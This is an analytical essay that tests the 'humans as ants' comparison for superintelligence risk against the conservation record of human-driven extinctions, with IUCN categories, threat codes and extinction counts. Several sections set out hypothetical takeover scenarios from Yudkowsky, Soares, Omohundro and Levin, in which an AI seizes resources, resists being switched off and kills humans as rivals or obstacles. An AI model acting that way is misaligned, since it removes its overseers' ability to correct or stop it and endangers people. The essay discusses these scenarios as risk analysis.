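# Habitat loss and deliberate killing as causes of human-driven extinctions, and what they suggest about superintelligence

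## The ant comparison and the terms needed to test it

Humans have driven many other species to extinction, and people who worry about very capable artificial intelligence (AI) often treat that history as a warning. They usually compare humanity to an anthill that builders destroy without a thought. A well-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from Reddit users in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. A teacher of AI had written that the media often presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media had got him wrong, and wrote that the danger was competence, not malice. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if "there's an anthill in the region to be flooded, too bad for the ants".

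Hawking worried about an AI that is both superintelligent and misaligned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" popular, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*). A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers and other people want.

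He claims that a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without wanting to. The engineer floods the anthill to generate electricity, not because he dislikes ants, and the ants can't stop him. Their deaths carry no weight in his decision. A single flooded anthill is enough to show that this can happen. But people who use the comparison often seem to mean that the strong usually destroy the weak this way, and that humans should therefore expect the same from a superintelligence. That is a claim about frequency, and arguments built on the ant comparison depend on it to different degrees. The critics in Undark mostly disputed whether superintelligence was near, or complained that talk of it distracted from present harms, but neither objection addresses the comparison. What humans have done to other species is relevant to it, and conservation scientists have documented that fairly carefully.

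### Extinct, extinct in the wild and threatened

The main record is the Red List, a database in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists species, their risk of extinction and the threats they face. IUCN's guidelines for assessors (2024) define a species as Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Assessors may presume this only after exhaustive surveys of the known and expected habitat, across the whole historic range and at suitable times of day and year, have found no individuals. Because this standard is demanding, formal listings tend to lag behind the extinctions themselves.

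A species is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation, or as a naturalised population well outside its old range. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, was Extinct in the Wild until breeders returned captive animals to the desert. Nitnaware's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* puts the number of mature animals at more than 1,200.

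A species is "threatened" if it is classed as Critically Endangered, Endangered or Vulnerable, in descending order of risk. To qualify, it must meet at least one of five numerical criteria, based on the speed of its decline, the size of its range, a small and shrinking population, a very small population, and a modelled probability of extinction. For instance, a species can qualify as Vulnerable if it has fewer than 10,000 mature individuals, the number is still falling and all of them belong to one subpopulation. The official criteria (IUCN, 2012) treat extinction as a chance process, so some species will remain in a high-risk category for decades without dying out.

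Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* gives recent totals of 50,633 threatened species out of 180,090 assessed, or 28 per cent. That percentage applies only to the assessed species and should not be extended to all life. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the assessed species are plants and 38 per cent are vertebrates, and that assessors have covered only a tiny fraction of the arthropods, the group that includes ants.

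None of these categories fits Hawking's anthill. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, distinguishes local extinction, the loss of one population, from regional and global extinction. A reservoir that drowns every ant in a valley causes a local extinction at most, and how ants as a whole have fared is a separate question. People fear that superintelligence could cause the global extinction of humans, which is a much larger event than the one in Hawking's image.

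The Red List leaves out species known to have died out before 1500. The date is a convention, but it is sensible because European ships began at about that time to carry people, livestock and stowaway animals to remote islands with no native mammals, and a new wave of extinctions followed. Travellers also began to leave written descriptions of the animals they met. In *Brown-Eyed, Milk-Giving… and Extinct*, MacPhee and Flemming describe using these accounts and the scientific literature to list the mammals lost since 1500. In 1997 they counted ninety species, and up to half of the names on their list differed from those on other lists.

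Dating errors caused part of the disagreement. Several lists had *Amblyrhiza*, a 300-pound Caribbean rodent, surviving into the sixteenth century, but radiometric dating put its extinction about 100,000 years ago. The opposite error, dating an extinction too early, affected the Jamaican monkey *Xenothrix*. MacPhee and Flemming found its bones in caves, mixed with those of European black rats, which reached the Americas only in Columbus's time. The monkey therefore probably lived into the modern period, and it belonged on the list.

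The 1500 cut-off excludes the prehistoric extinctions of North America and Australia and the early ones in Polynesia, although people may have helped cause many of them. The count covers only the age of ocean travel and industry, a small part of the time that humans have been killing animals.

### Five pressures on wildlife

Conservation scientists usually sort the human pressures that act on wildlife itself into five direct drivers.

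- Land and sea use change, or habitat loss, is the conversion or degradation of the places where species live, chiefly for farming. Mining can do it too. Diamond mines and planned energy projects on the coast of South Africa and Namibia moved the desert rain frog from Near Threatened to Vulnerable, according to the IUCN Amphibian Specialist Group's *Updated IUCN Red List assessments improve amphibian conservation knowledge across key regions*. At sea, the magazine Discover reports, 125 of the 201 mollusc species that live only at hydrothermal vents are at risk, with deep-sea mining as the threat.
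- Direct exploitation is hunting, fishing and collecting. Whalers killed sei whales for meat and oil, and the population has roughly tripled since the 1970s under international protection, by an estimate that Nitnaware cites.
- Pollution, together with water extraction, is a principal reason why 44 per cent of the 5,586 freshwater molluscs in a recent IUCN assessment are at risk, as Down To Earth reports.
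- Invasive species are species that people have moved to a new place, where they harm native ones. Zebra mussels attach themselves to the shells of native mussels, and one victim, the fanshell, now occupies a tenth of its historical range in the United States.
- Climate change is melting the sea ice on which Arctic seals rest and breed. Three species of them moved closer to extinction in the update that IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) announced.

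A driver is a pressure on a species, not the motive behind it. If one person shoots a bird for food and another shoots the same kind of bird to protect a cherry crop, the driver is the same. Counting extinctions by driver therefore can't settle whether Hawking's engineer fairly represents humanity.

IUCN allows assessors to list a species as threatened even when they cannot identify any threat, because the criteria are based on symptoms such as a falling population. The threat may also have no human cause. The Montserrat oriole, for example, went from Near Threatened to Critically Endangered in 2000 because volcanic eruptions had destroyed two-thirds of its remaining habitat. Akçakaya and colleagues remark that it is often easier to tell that a species is threatened than to tell why. People's intentions are harder still to establish, and for most species this takes separate evidence.

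### Sorting killings by motive

To apply the ant comparison to a killing, it helps to know what the killer wanted. One way to find out is to ask what the killer would have lost if the animals had escaped alive.

A whaler whose whales escape goes home with nothing. This is killing for use: deliberate killing to obtain the animal's body or its products.

Killing to remove means deliberately killing an animal because it is a threat, a competitor or a nuisance. The government of Mauritius, for example, organised a cull of the Mauritian flying fox, a native fruit bat that feeds in orchards. The species is now Endangered as a result, according to Discover Wildlife's *IUCN Red List update*. Fruit growers only wanted the bats gone from their orchards and had no use for them dead.

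Side-effect killing means causing deaths through an activity aimed at something else. The mining company on the Namibian coast would dig up the same diamonds if every frog moved away first. The term applies whether or not anyone foresaw the deaths. Hawking's project manager could know about the anthill, while the engineers in Undark's retelling may not notice it. The two cases might differ morally, but both are side-effect killing because the dam would work just as well if the ants were alive on higher ground.

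A killing can have more than one motive. A rancher who shoots a wolf to protect the sheep may also sell the pelt, so the death belongs in two categories.

### Indifference and hostility

Indifference means giving no weight, or almost none, to what happens to the victim. Hostility means wanting the victim harmed or dead for its own sake. Deliberate killing does not require hostility. A whaler can kill on purpose for a whole working life while wanting only oil and meat and giving no weight to the whale's death. The same may be true of the grower and the bats.

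In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI has the task of making as many paper clips as possible. In Undark's summary, such a machine might turn everything into paper clips, including people, which is killing for use. It would also have a reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off, which is killing to remove. Hawking's dam is an example of killing as a side effect. An indifferent machine could therefore kill in all three ways without hating people.

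Hostility is much narrower. A hostile killer would be dissatisfied if the animals got away alive, even with no use for their bodies and no conflict over land. Dam builders are not like this, and there is no reason to think that most hunters are. Hostility is most likely in killing to remove, since a farmer who has lost lambs to a predator may well come to hate it. Even there, it is difficult to detect afterwards, because shooting a wolf out of hatred leaves the same trace as shooting it for practical reasons.

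People who kill an animal without hostility are not necessarily indifferent to it. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and they have multiplied where people have broken up the natural habitat. The IUCN includes removing cowbirds among the measures that may protect a threatened species. The people who trap them for this purpose plainly care about birds, and they can give a cowbird's life some weight and still decide to end it.

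Hawking's image combines two separate claims, that the engineer bears the ants no malice and that he wants nothing from them. If the record turned out to be full of hunting, the first claim could still hold, but the second would be in doubt. The second matters a lot to the weaker party, because a victim with something the killer wants cannot hope to be overlooked. Hawking also looked beyond the dam example. In another answer from the same session, which Tegmark also reprinted, he followed the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in expecting an extremely intelligent AI to acquire resources for whatever goal it had, with bad results for "humans whose resources get taken away". Those people would lose what they live on, as animals do when a forest becomes a field.

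### Where habitat loss and invasive species belong

Habitat loss is nearly always side-effect killing. A farmer who clears a forest wants the soil, and the forest animals die because they have nowhere left to feed or breed. The exception is when people drain or burn land to drive an animal out, which is a slower form of killing to remove. In Australia's Great Artesian Basin, landholders sank bores for groundwater, which also feeds the springs where the snail *Fonscochlea accepta* lives. They were not trying to kill the snails. The case also shows that indifference can end. Down To Earth reports that IUCN moved the snail from Vulnerable to Near Threatened after an effort to cap bores in part of the basin.

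Invasive species are harder to classify. In *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions*, Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn (2016) used Red List data on plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that alien species were the second most common threat associated with extinctions since 1500, and the most common for vertebrates. The harm done by stowaways such as the black rat was clearly unintended, since nobody meant to bring them, but people moved many other species on purpose.

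The cane toad is the standard example. Australians released it in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane, so the purpose was killing to remove. But the toad is poisonous to the native predators that eat it. Discover Wildlife reports that one of them, the Mitchell's water monitor, has declined by 97 per cent in some areas. Nobody wanted the monitors dead or stood to gain from their deaths, so this is side-effect killing even though the release was intentional. Settlers also brought cats to Australia, as pets and mousers, and by one estimate feral cats there now kill about 600 million reptiles a year. Those deaths are side-effect killing too. The classification depends on what people wanted to happen to the victim, not on whether they intended the act that led to its death.

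Hawking attributed the danger to competence, and the engineer in his example gets the planned reservoir. The toads differ from the dam in this respect, because the people who released them got very little control of the beetles and could not remove the toads afterward.

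## Three readings of how humans have treated weaker species

People who compare humanity's future with what has happened to other species disagree about how humans have treated those species. Some think humans mostly wipe out animals without caring either way. Others think a stronger party kills on purpose, at least once the weaker one can get in its way. Still others point out that humans share the planet with a huge number of species and leave most of them alone.

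For short, these are the indifference, deliberate-killing and coexistence readings. The people who hold them mostly write about AI, and they argue from single cases, such as ants under a bulldozer or jellyfish off a beach, instead of counting extinctions. But each reading depends on a claim about what usually happens between the strong and the weak, so the history of other species is evidence for or against it.

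### Indifference

The best-known sentence on this side comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008): the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but you are made of atoms that it could use for something else. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things by placing atoms and molecules. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless it chose the new arrangement with living things in mind.

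The AI he describes is indifferent, but it wants the atoms, so this is killing for use and not a side effect.

The construction site in Torres (2017), *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, is a better example of a side effect. Torres wrote the article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in reply to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had argued that people who fear AI imagine it with human vices such as vengefulness and a love of fighting. Torres argued that AI could be dangerous without these vices. People want to build suburbs on land where ants want to build underground colonies, and people have bulldozers because they are more intelligent. The builders commit what Torres calls an "ant genocide" even though they have nothing against ants. Hawking's dam is another example of harm as a side effect, and Tegmark reuses it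 in *Life 3.0*.

Torres also said that a machine doesn't need feelings to do harm. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe would wreck a city without feeling anything.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

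Put together, the case has three premises.

1. The stronger party can reshape the environment, and the weaker party cannot stop it.
2. The stronger party's goals leave out the weaker party's survival.
3. Both depend on the same resources, so that what one takes the other loses.

If all three hold, the weaker party dies although nobody wanted it dead.

Yudkowsky defended the premise about power with a calculation. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and nothing in physics rules out a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. That brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He guessed that it might need about a week to acquire equally fast tools for acting on the world, though he admitted that he had simply imagined how it would get them. Another MIRI paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon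 and colleagues, argues for great power differently. It starts from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, and would then soon leave people far behind.

The premise about goals is harder to accept for a superintelligence than for a bulldozer, because a superintelligence might be expected to work out that killing everyone is wrong. Yudkowsky replies with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve more or less any goal. When he included it in a list of statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge. Soares adds a reason to expect goals to go astray in practice. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said that developers grow their systems by training rather than designing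 them piece by piece. Evolution "trained" humans in a similar way, giving them a taste for sugar and fat that kept their ancestors fed but that people later used technology to satisfy with foods like Oreos.

Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire shared resources "without regard for anyone else's safety", though nobody had programmed it to do so. Hawking followed him on this point. In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of an AI that encloses the sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth without the AI having to attack anyone.

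In their dealings with animals, humans fit two of the three premises. They plainly have the power, and they compete with animals for resources, at least on land that people want to farm. They fit the other premise only partly, because they do not leave animals out of their goals entirely. In Australia, for example, people capped bores to save a spring snail.

The construction-site argument also has a gap. Torres says that human extinction could happen "for the very same reason" that builders destroy ant colonies. But builders destroy only the colonies on their site, and a species of ant may have colonies across half a continent. Torres therefore needs evidence that side effects can wipe out a whole species, including the members that live nowhere near the site.

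Yudkowsky himself warned against relying on comparisons of this kind. He wrote that people imagine a smarter-than-human AI as a human genius, a civilisation from the future, or a different species, and he called all three kinds of metaphor unreliable. He thought the species comparison was the closest, but that it did not help with detailed stories. He illustrated it by writing that a wolf cannot understand how a gun works. The example shows the difference in power well, but it fits the indifference reading poorly because people who shoot wolves usually intend to kill them.

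### Deliberate killing

Ants can't do much about a bulldozer. People would certainly try, and the writer John Clark Levin thinks that this changes the outcome.

Levin considers a scenario in which AI-run industry grows explosively and ruins the planet for human life. In the indifference reading, people die as a by-product of that growth. Levin finds this implausible because people would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil away. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat.

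He argues that people would die passively only if two unlikely things were both true. The AI would have to take away all of humanity's power almost at once. It would also need a preference about human life strong enough to make it disarm people without killing them, even if that was harder, yet too weak to stop it from killing billions of them afterwards with its factories.

His case comes down to four premises.

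1. The weaker party notices what is happening and fights back.
2. Its resistance, or something it might do later, could cost the stronger party a good deal.
3. The stronger party finds it easier to kill the weaker one than to contain it.
4. Once the weaker party's defences fail, nothing stops the killing partway.

Soares, who usually argues from indifference, accepts much of this. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be much easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent this. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. So he has two arguments that an AI would kill us, one from indifference and one in which it kills to remove a danger. Omohundro's chess robot could have a similar motive, since he expects it to resist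 being turned off, and its owners are the people most likely to turn it off.

Levin supports the premise about failed defences with comparisons to human disasters. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but a massacre may follow as soon as the army loses. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces an impact that only some passengers survive. He concludes that a superintelligence would probably kill either a small number of people or nearly all of them.

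Levin's airliner comparison is loose, as he says, but his prediction can be checked at least roughly against what has happened to animals. If partial destruction is as rare as he thinks, human pressure should have left few species badly reduced but alive. Sei whales are an obvious counterexample, because whalers cut their population down and then stopped under international protection. But Levin is talking about a victim that the stronger party has reason to fear, and the whales took no part in the decision to stop and posed no threat to the whaling industry.

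Levin also differs from the other writers in how he pictures a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares picture one that coldly calculates what serves its goal. Levin thinks that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a persona that is hallucinating, psychotic or consciously malicious, and he expects some of this to carry over to more capable systems. An AI that killed out of malice would be fully hostile, but the rest of his argument requires only an AI that kills to remove a danger.

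The weakest point in Levin's case is timing. Yudkowsky wrote that by the time a person has finished thinking "I should do something", the AI has already won. If he is right, people would be in the position of the ants. There would be no war, and the AI would not need Levin's balanced preference, because it would have no reason to disarm people gently before carrying out its plans. Levin presumably thinks events would move more slowly. How humans treat other animals cannot settle how fast an AI would move.

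The record can show how people treat animals that threaten or compete with them, such as wolves, big cats, and fruit bats in orchards, which is the nearest equivalent to resistance. Hunting for meat, oil or feathers is also deliberate, but it supports Levin less than it seems to. Nobody hunted whales because they were dangerous. If hunters turned out to have killed off most extinct species, deliberate killing would be the better description of the record, but Levin's explanation that the strong kill what resists them would still need its own evidence.

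### Coexistence

Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks both sides have picked unusual cases. His essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is partly an answer to Bostrom's fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. Bostrom leaves the ending open, but the fable suggests that the owl will harm the sparrows. Brennan-Marquez accepts that a superintelligence might behave like the owl, but he argues that this seldom happens between unequal agents with different goals. He sorts the usual outcomes into mutualism, conflict avoidance and indifference.

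In mutualism, both sides gain. Bacteria in the human gut help with digestion and get somewhere to live. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, which the wolves could easily eat. Zoologists think the monkeys get protection from other predators, while the wolves find it easier to catch rodents. Mutualism is also possible when the gap in power is much wider. People could probably eradicate bees with enough effort, but bees pollinate crops, so people have a reason to protect them.

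In conflict avoidance, creatures that could hurt each other mostly keep apart. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish, for example, swims somewhere else. Conflict avoidance can still involve a lot of killing. People swat enormous numbers of mosquitoes without endangering mosquitoes as a group.

Brennan-Marquez uses "indifference" to mean paying no attention. His example is plankton, which go on living though most people never think about them. He considers this the most common relation between humans and weaker species, and suspects it may be the best guide to how a superintelligence would treat people.

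His argument has these premises.

1. When agents of unequal power have conflicting goals, they usually reach one of these arrangements, and catastrophe is rare.
2. Destroying an opponent gets more expensive the further it goes, because the survivors adapt and hit back, so avoiding or sharing is often cheaper.
3. Greater ability makes avoidance and cooperation cheaper as well as destruction, so it gives no reason by itself to expect more catastrophes.

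To explain the last one, he imagines that people acquire a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy. They might use it to wipe jellyfish out, but if it also let a diver deal with just the jellyfish in front of her, most people would be content with that. He thinks added ability would help cooperation even more. He draws on the AI researcher Katja Grace, who asked why humans do not trade with ants. Ants could do useful work in very small spaces, but nobody can explain the job to them. A superintelligence would have no such difficulty with people.

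He admits that indifference can kill. Humans have left many rainforest plants and animals much worse off through indifference, without setting out to harm them.

This concession matters more than he allows, because people give the rainforest animals and the plankton the same amount of attention, but they have wanted the forest's land and have not, so far, wanted much of what plankton live on. Both sides therefore agree that the strong often ignore the weak, but disagree about how often the strong want the same resources as the weak. A superintelligence that wanted the whole solar system would want all of humanity's resources.

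Brennan-Marquez's count of outcomes has problems too. He is probably right that humans ignore or avoid far more ocean species than the number of mammal species they have ever met, but species that people have hardly encountered are weak evidence of what happens when people do encounter them. Observers also find arrangements like the one between the geladas and the wolves only where both species are still alive. If a species died out early in its dealings with humans, nobody today can describe the relationship as an equilibrium. And more than a quarter of the species assessed for the Red List are threatened, though not always by people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophe is negligible.

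His claim about ability can at least be tested, because humans have become much more capable over time. If more power brings as many new ways to coexist as to destroy, extinctions should not have become more common as human power grew. The wave of island extinctions that followed the spread of European ships after 1500 is evidence against him. It might be a poor test, though, because the sailors did not understand what the rats on their ships would do, while a superintelligence would presumably understand the effects of its actions.

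Mutualism may also be temporary. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, as Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. On this view, usefulness protects the weaker party only until the stronger one finds a better substitute. Bees, for example, are safe until someone builds a cheaper pollinator, and after that only if people would miss them.

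### The points in dispute

The three readings lead to different expectations about extinct and threatened species. They part on six factual questions.

1. Which cause dominates? If farming, building and introduced animals account for most extinctions, that favours the indifference reading, because those deaths are nearly always side effects. A record made up mostly of hunting and extermination would favour deliberate killing. Past extinctions and present threats need separate answers, since a cause that has finished off few species so far may be endangering many now. Counts by driver will not be enough, because they leave out the killers' motives. Brennan-Marquez has little at stake here. He cares how many species humans have destroyed, whatever the cause.

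2. Does killing for use end species? There is some reason to doubt it. The last few animals are hard to find, and a hunter who wants meat or oil can switch to something more common. If hunters have killed off species anyway, Yudkowsky's remark about atoms has closer parallels in the record than Hawking's dam does. It would also be bad news for anyone who hopes that people will survive by being useful, unless they are more useful alive.

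3. Do side effects end species? A farmer who clears a forest does not go looking for the survivors, so one might expect some to escape. On the other hand, he has no reason to stop when they become rare, because his field is worth the same however many are left. Torres and Soares both need side effects to be capable of killing the last member of a species. Levin could accept that they are, and say that it happens only to victims that don't understand what is going on.

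4. Which kinds of species suffer, and from what? Torres argues from ants, and Brennan-Marquez from jellyfish, mosquitoes and plankton. Humans are large mammals that breed slowly, and they also live on every continent and can eat almost anything. If large animals die from different causes than small ones, or die out more easily, then the favourite examples on both sides are poor guides to what might happen to people. Their wide range and varied diet may count in their favour.

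5. How far do losses go? Levin expects destruction to be nearly complete or fairly slight, with little between. Brennan-Marquez expects a great deal of harm that stops short of catastrophe, as with mosquitoes. The indifference reading fits either result, depending on how much of the shared resource the stronger party takes. This makes it important to separate species that have died out from those that have merely become scarce. A species that has lost nine-tenths of its members has survived, but few people would be reassured to hear that humanity would do the same.

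6. Is sparing the weak cheap enough to happen? Brennan-Marquez thinks that avoiding or sharing often costs less than destroying. Soares thinks that killing people would cost less than guarding against them, although some of his critics reply that a superintelligence could keep humanity alive for a minute fraction of its resources. A low price is not sufficient by itself, because somebody has to care enough to pay it. Humans have sometimes paid to save animals that are of no use to them, and have often declined when the price was small. How often they have done each, and for which animals, is a matter of record.

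## How an extinction is assigned to a cause

Which cause ranks as having ended the most species depends partly on how scientists count. Most counts start from the threats that specialists have entered on the Red List. To count extinctions linked to hunting, for example, a researcher searches for extinct species with hunting among their threats, so the count can be no more accurate than the entries.

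An assessor may be able to watch loggers fell the trees that a living species nests in, but the evidence for a species that died out in 1700 may be a few museum skins, some bones and a sailor's account, so the assessor has to use judgment to assign a cause. For example, the Jamaican monkey's bones lay among those of black rats, which suggests that the two animals overlapped but not that rats caused the monkey's extinction. British Columbia uses a version of IUCN's threat classification for its own wildlife. In its *Guidance for Threat Assessments* (2023), the provincial government asks assessors to include threats that they have observed, inferred or only suspected, and to write down their reasons.

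Information about threats can also help establish that a species is extinct. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* give assessors two models for separating Extinct species from those that are Critically Endangered and possibly extinct, one based on threats and the other on records and surveys.

### Twelve categories of threat

IUCN and the Conservation Measures Partnership (CMP), a group of conservation organisations, released the first version of their joint classification of threats in 2007, and both have revised it since. IUCN's version has twelve broad categories, including farming, mining, transport, pollution and climate change. The last category is for threats that don't fit the others.

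Habitat loss isn't one of the twelve categories. A forest cleared for soya counts under agriculture, one cleared for a suburb under development, and one flooded by a reservoir under "natural system modifications". Anyone who wants a total for habitat loss has to add up several categories without counting the same species twice.

Biological resource use, the category that matters most for judging motive, covers hunting, fishing, plant gathering and logging. Hunting kills animals directly, while logging removes their habitat, so *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process* regrouped the threats to mammals by their effects.

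IUCN-CMP's *Classification of Direct Threats to the Conservation of Ecosystems & Species* covers human actions that could be threats, but not the people responsible or the size of the harm. Assessors score the size separately. In British Columbia, they estimate what share of the population a threat will reach within ten years, then how much of that share it will destroy over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A threat that reaches half the animals and kills half of those would reduce the population by a quarter, which counts as a high impact.

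These scores cover only present and future threats. For an extinct species, researchers usually have only a list of threats, which doesn't show whether hunting killed a handful of birds or nearly all of them.

### Codes for motive

Within biological resource use, IUCN has finer codes that come close to recording what the killer wanted. The ones for hunting and trapping land animals are these:

| Code | IUCN's wording | Kind of killing |
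|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | Intentional use | Killing for use |
| 5.1.2 | Unintentional effects | Side-effect killing |
| 5.1.3 | Persecution/control | Killing to remove |
| 5.1.4 | Motivation unknown/unrecorded | Unclear |

The fishing codes make the same distinctions, and also separate small-scale from large-scale fishing. Logging has codes for intentional use and unintentional effects but none for persecution. If an owl loses its nesting hole to loggers, the harm is therefore classed as an unintentional effect, in the same broad category as killing whales for oil.

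An assessor can give a species several codes, so wolves that people kill both for pelts and to protect sheep would have 5.1.1 and 5.1.3 (persecution or control). But no code is specific to hostility, and 5.1.3 covers killing out of hatred as well as killing for practical reasons.

Few published counts use these codes, and those that do mostly cover living species. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* covers 14,663 species that people use. Biological resource use is listed as a threat to 5,775 species that are not in danger of extinction and 1,859 that are. It is not listed as a threat to the other 7,029. However, the analysis pools all the hunting and fishing codes, so if some people keep a parrot species as pets and others shoot it as a pest, use counts as a threat to that species even if only the shooting harms it.

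*Prevalence of sustainable and unsustainable use of wild species* separated deliberate use from the other codes and gave a range to account for unknown motives. The lower figure counted only species with a clearly intentional threat, and the upper figure added species whose assessors had recorded the motive as unknown.

In *Disentangling the global drivers of species use and use-driven extinction risk*, Morton, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues tried to identify the purpose from what the assessors wrote. They started with 1,558 threatened or near-threatened bird and mammal species with biological resource use as a current threat. A program searched more than 39,000 sentences for phrases that linked the harm to a particular use. It found strong evidence of such a link for 518 species, or a third. The most common harmful use was food for mammals (241 species) and the pet trade for birds (140). For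 many of the other species, the assessors mentioned trapping or collection without giving a purpose.

A third is low for birds and mammals, which scientists know far better than most groups. None of these counts separates the extinct species that people killed for use from those they killed as pests. That information has to come from the histories of particular species.

### Three ways of counting ten extinctions

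Even with perfect lists of causes, researchers would have to choose how to add them up. Suppose ten species have died out. Hunting alone caused three of the extinctions, invasive species alone caused one, and habitat loss alone caused one. Invasive species and habitat loss together caused three more, invasive species and hunting together caused one, and all three together caused the last.

| Cause | Species it helped to end | Species it ended alone | Total with equal shares |
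|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | 6 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Hunting | 5 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Habitat loss | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |

The last column divides each extinction equally among its causes. Invasive species were the only cause of one extinction, one of two causes of four others, and one of three causes of another, so their total is 1 + 4/2 + 1/3 ≈ 3.33.

Invasive species lead in the first column and hunting in the other two, although all three columns use the same causes for each species. The first column shows how often a cause played a part. It adds up to 16 for ten extinctions because some had more than one cause, so the six involving invasive species can also count toward other causes. The second shows how often a cause seems to have been enough by itself, which is the count needed to judge whether side effects alone can end a species, but it leaves out half of the extinctions. The third divides each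 extinction equally among its causes, so it adds up to ten, but it assumes that those causes mattered equally, which nobody has measured.

### Alien species in 300 of 935 extinctions

*Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, 2019) applied the first two rules to all 935 species (782 animals and 153 plants) that the 2017 Red List classed as extinct, possibly extinct or extinct in the wild. It tested some researchers' argument that introduced, or alien, species do no more damage than native ones that become superabundant. The Wildlife Society's press account, *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries*, gives the total as 953, apparently because someone swapped two digits.

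Alien species were among the causes of 300 extinctions, or 32 per cent. Native species were among the causes of only 28, and never the sole cause. Among animals, alien species contributed to 33.4 per cent of extinctions and biological resource use to 18.8 per cent. Among plants, the figures were 25.5 and 23.5 per cent, a difference of three species.

Alien species were the only known cause of 126 extinctions. Biological resource use, which includes hunting and harvesting, contributed to 183. Alien species also contributed to about 87 of those 183, so biological resource use was the sole cause of at most about 96.

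Splitting each extinction equally among its causes gives the same order. Besides the 126 extinctions attributed to alien species alone, 174 had alien species as one of several causes, with an average of 2.7 causes each. An equal split assigns at least 64 of these to alien species, for a total of about 190. Biological resource use gets at most 140, which assumes it was the sole cause of all 96 and one of only two causes in each of the other 87. Unlike in the invented example, alien species rank above hunting and harvesting under all three rules.

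The Wildlife Society reports that the researchers were surprised because they had expected habitat destruction to be the leading cause. But they kept IUCN's broad categories, dividing only the one for problematic species, so they compared alien species separately with farming, with building and with dams. If all the forms of habitat loss were added together, the leading cause might be different.

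The result also depends on which species are counted. Alien species ranked second among causes in Bellard and colleagues' earlier count, which left out invertebrates. The later count included arachnids and millipedes, and alien species contributed to every recorded extinction in those two groups. More recently, Saban and Wiens attributed most of 912 extinctions to invasive species on islands, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*.

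Counting species also gives a very different result from counting human decisions. People took the rosy wolfsnail, a predator, to islands across the South Pacific to control the giant African land snail. It ate the islands' native snails instead, and according to Blackburn and colleagues it is thought to have driven at least 134 species extinct. That is nearly half as many as the 300 extinctions that all alien species combined helped to cause. The native snails' deaths were a side effect, like those of the cane toad's victims.

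The 126 species are useful evidence for Torres, whose argument requires that side effects can wipe out whole species. Side effects apparently can do this without hunting, provided that the lists of causes for those species are complete.

### Missing and interacting causes

Assessors gave no cause for 461 of the 935 species, almost half. Leaving these species out raises the share of extinctions involving alien species from 32 to 63 per cent. The higher figure is right only if the unexplained extinctions resemble the explained ones, which seems doubtful. Sailors and naturalists wrote about the big animals that people ate, but probably left no account of a beetle that disappeared with its patch of forest. Hunting may therefore be overrepresented among the known causes.

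More research can fill some of the gaps, at least for living animals. *Diel niche variation in mammalian declines in the Anthropocene* found 676 declining mammals with no known human threat in its data. A search of a handbook of mammals and the wider literature then identified threats for all but 27. Such literature is unlikely to exist for an extinct snail.

When assessors do list several causes, the list doesn't show how they combined. A population might have survived either hunting or rats alone but not both, so removing either one would have saved it. Or each might have been enough to wipe it out, so removing only one would not have saved it. Assessors would list hunting and an alien species in both cases. Counting half an extinction for each cause doesn't describe either case very well.

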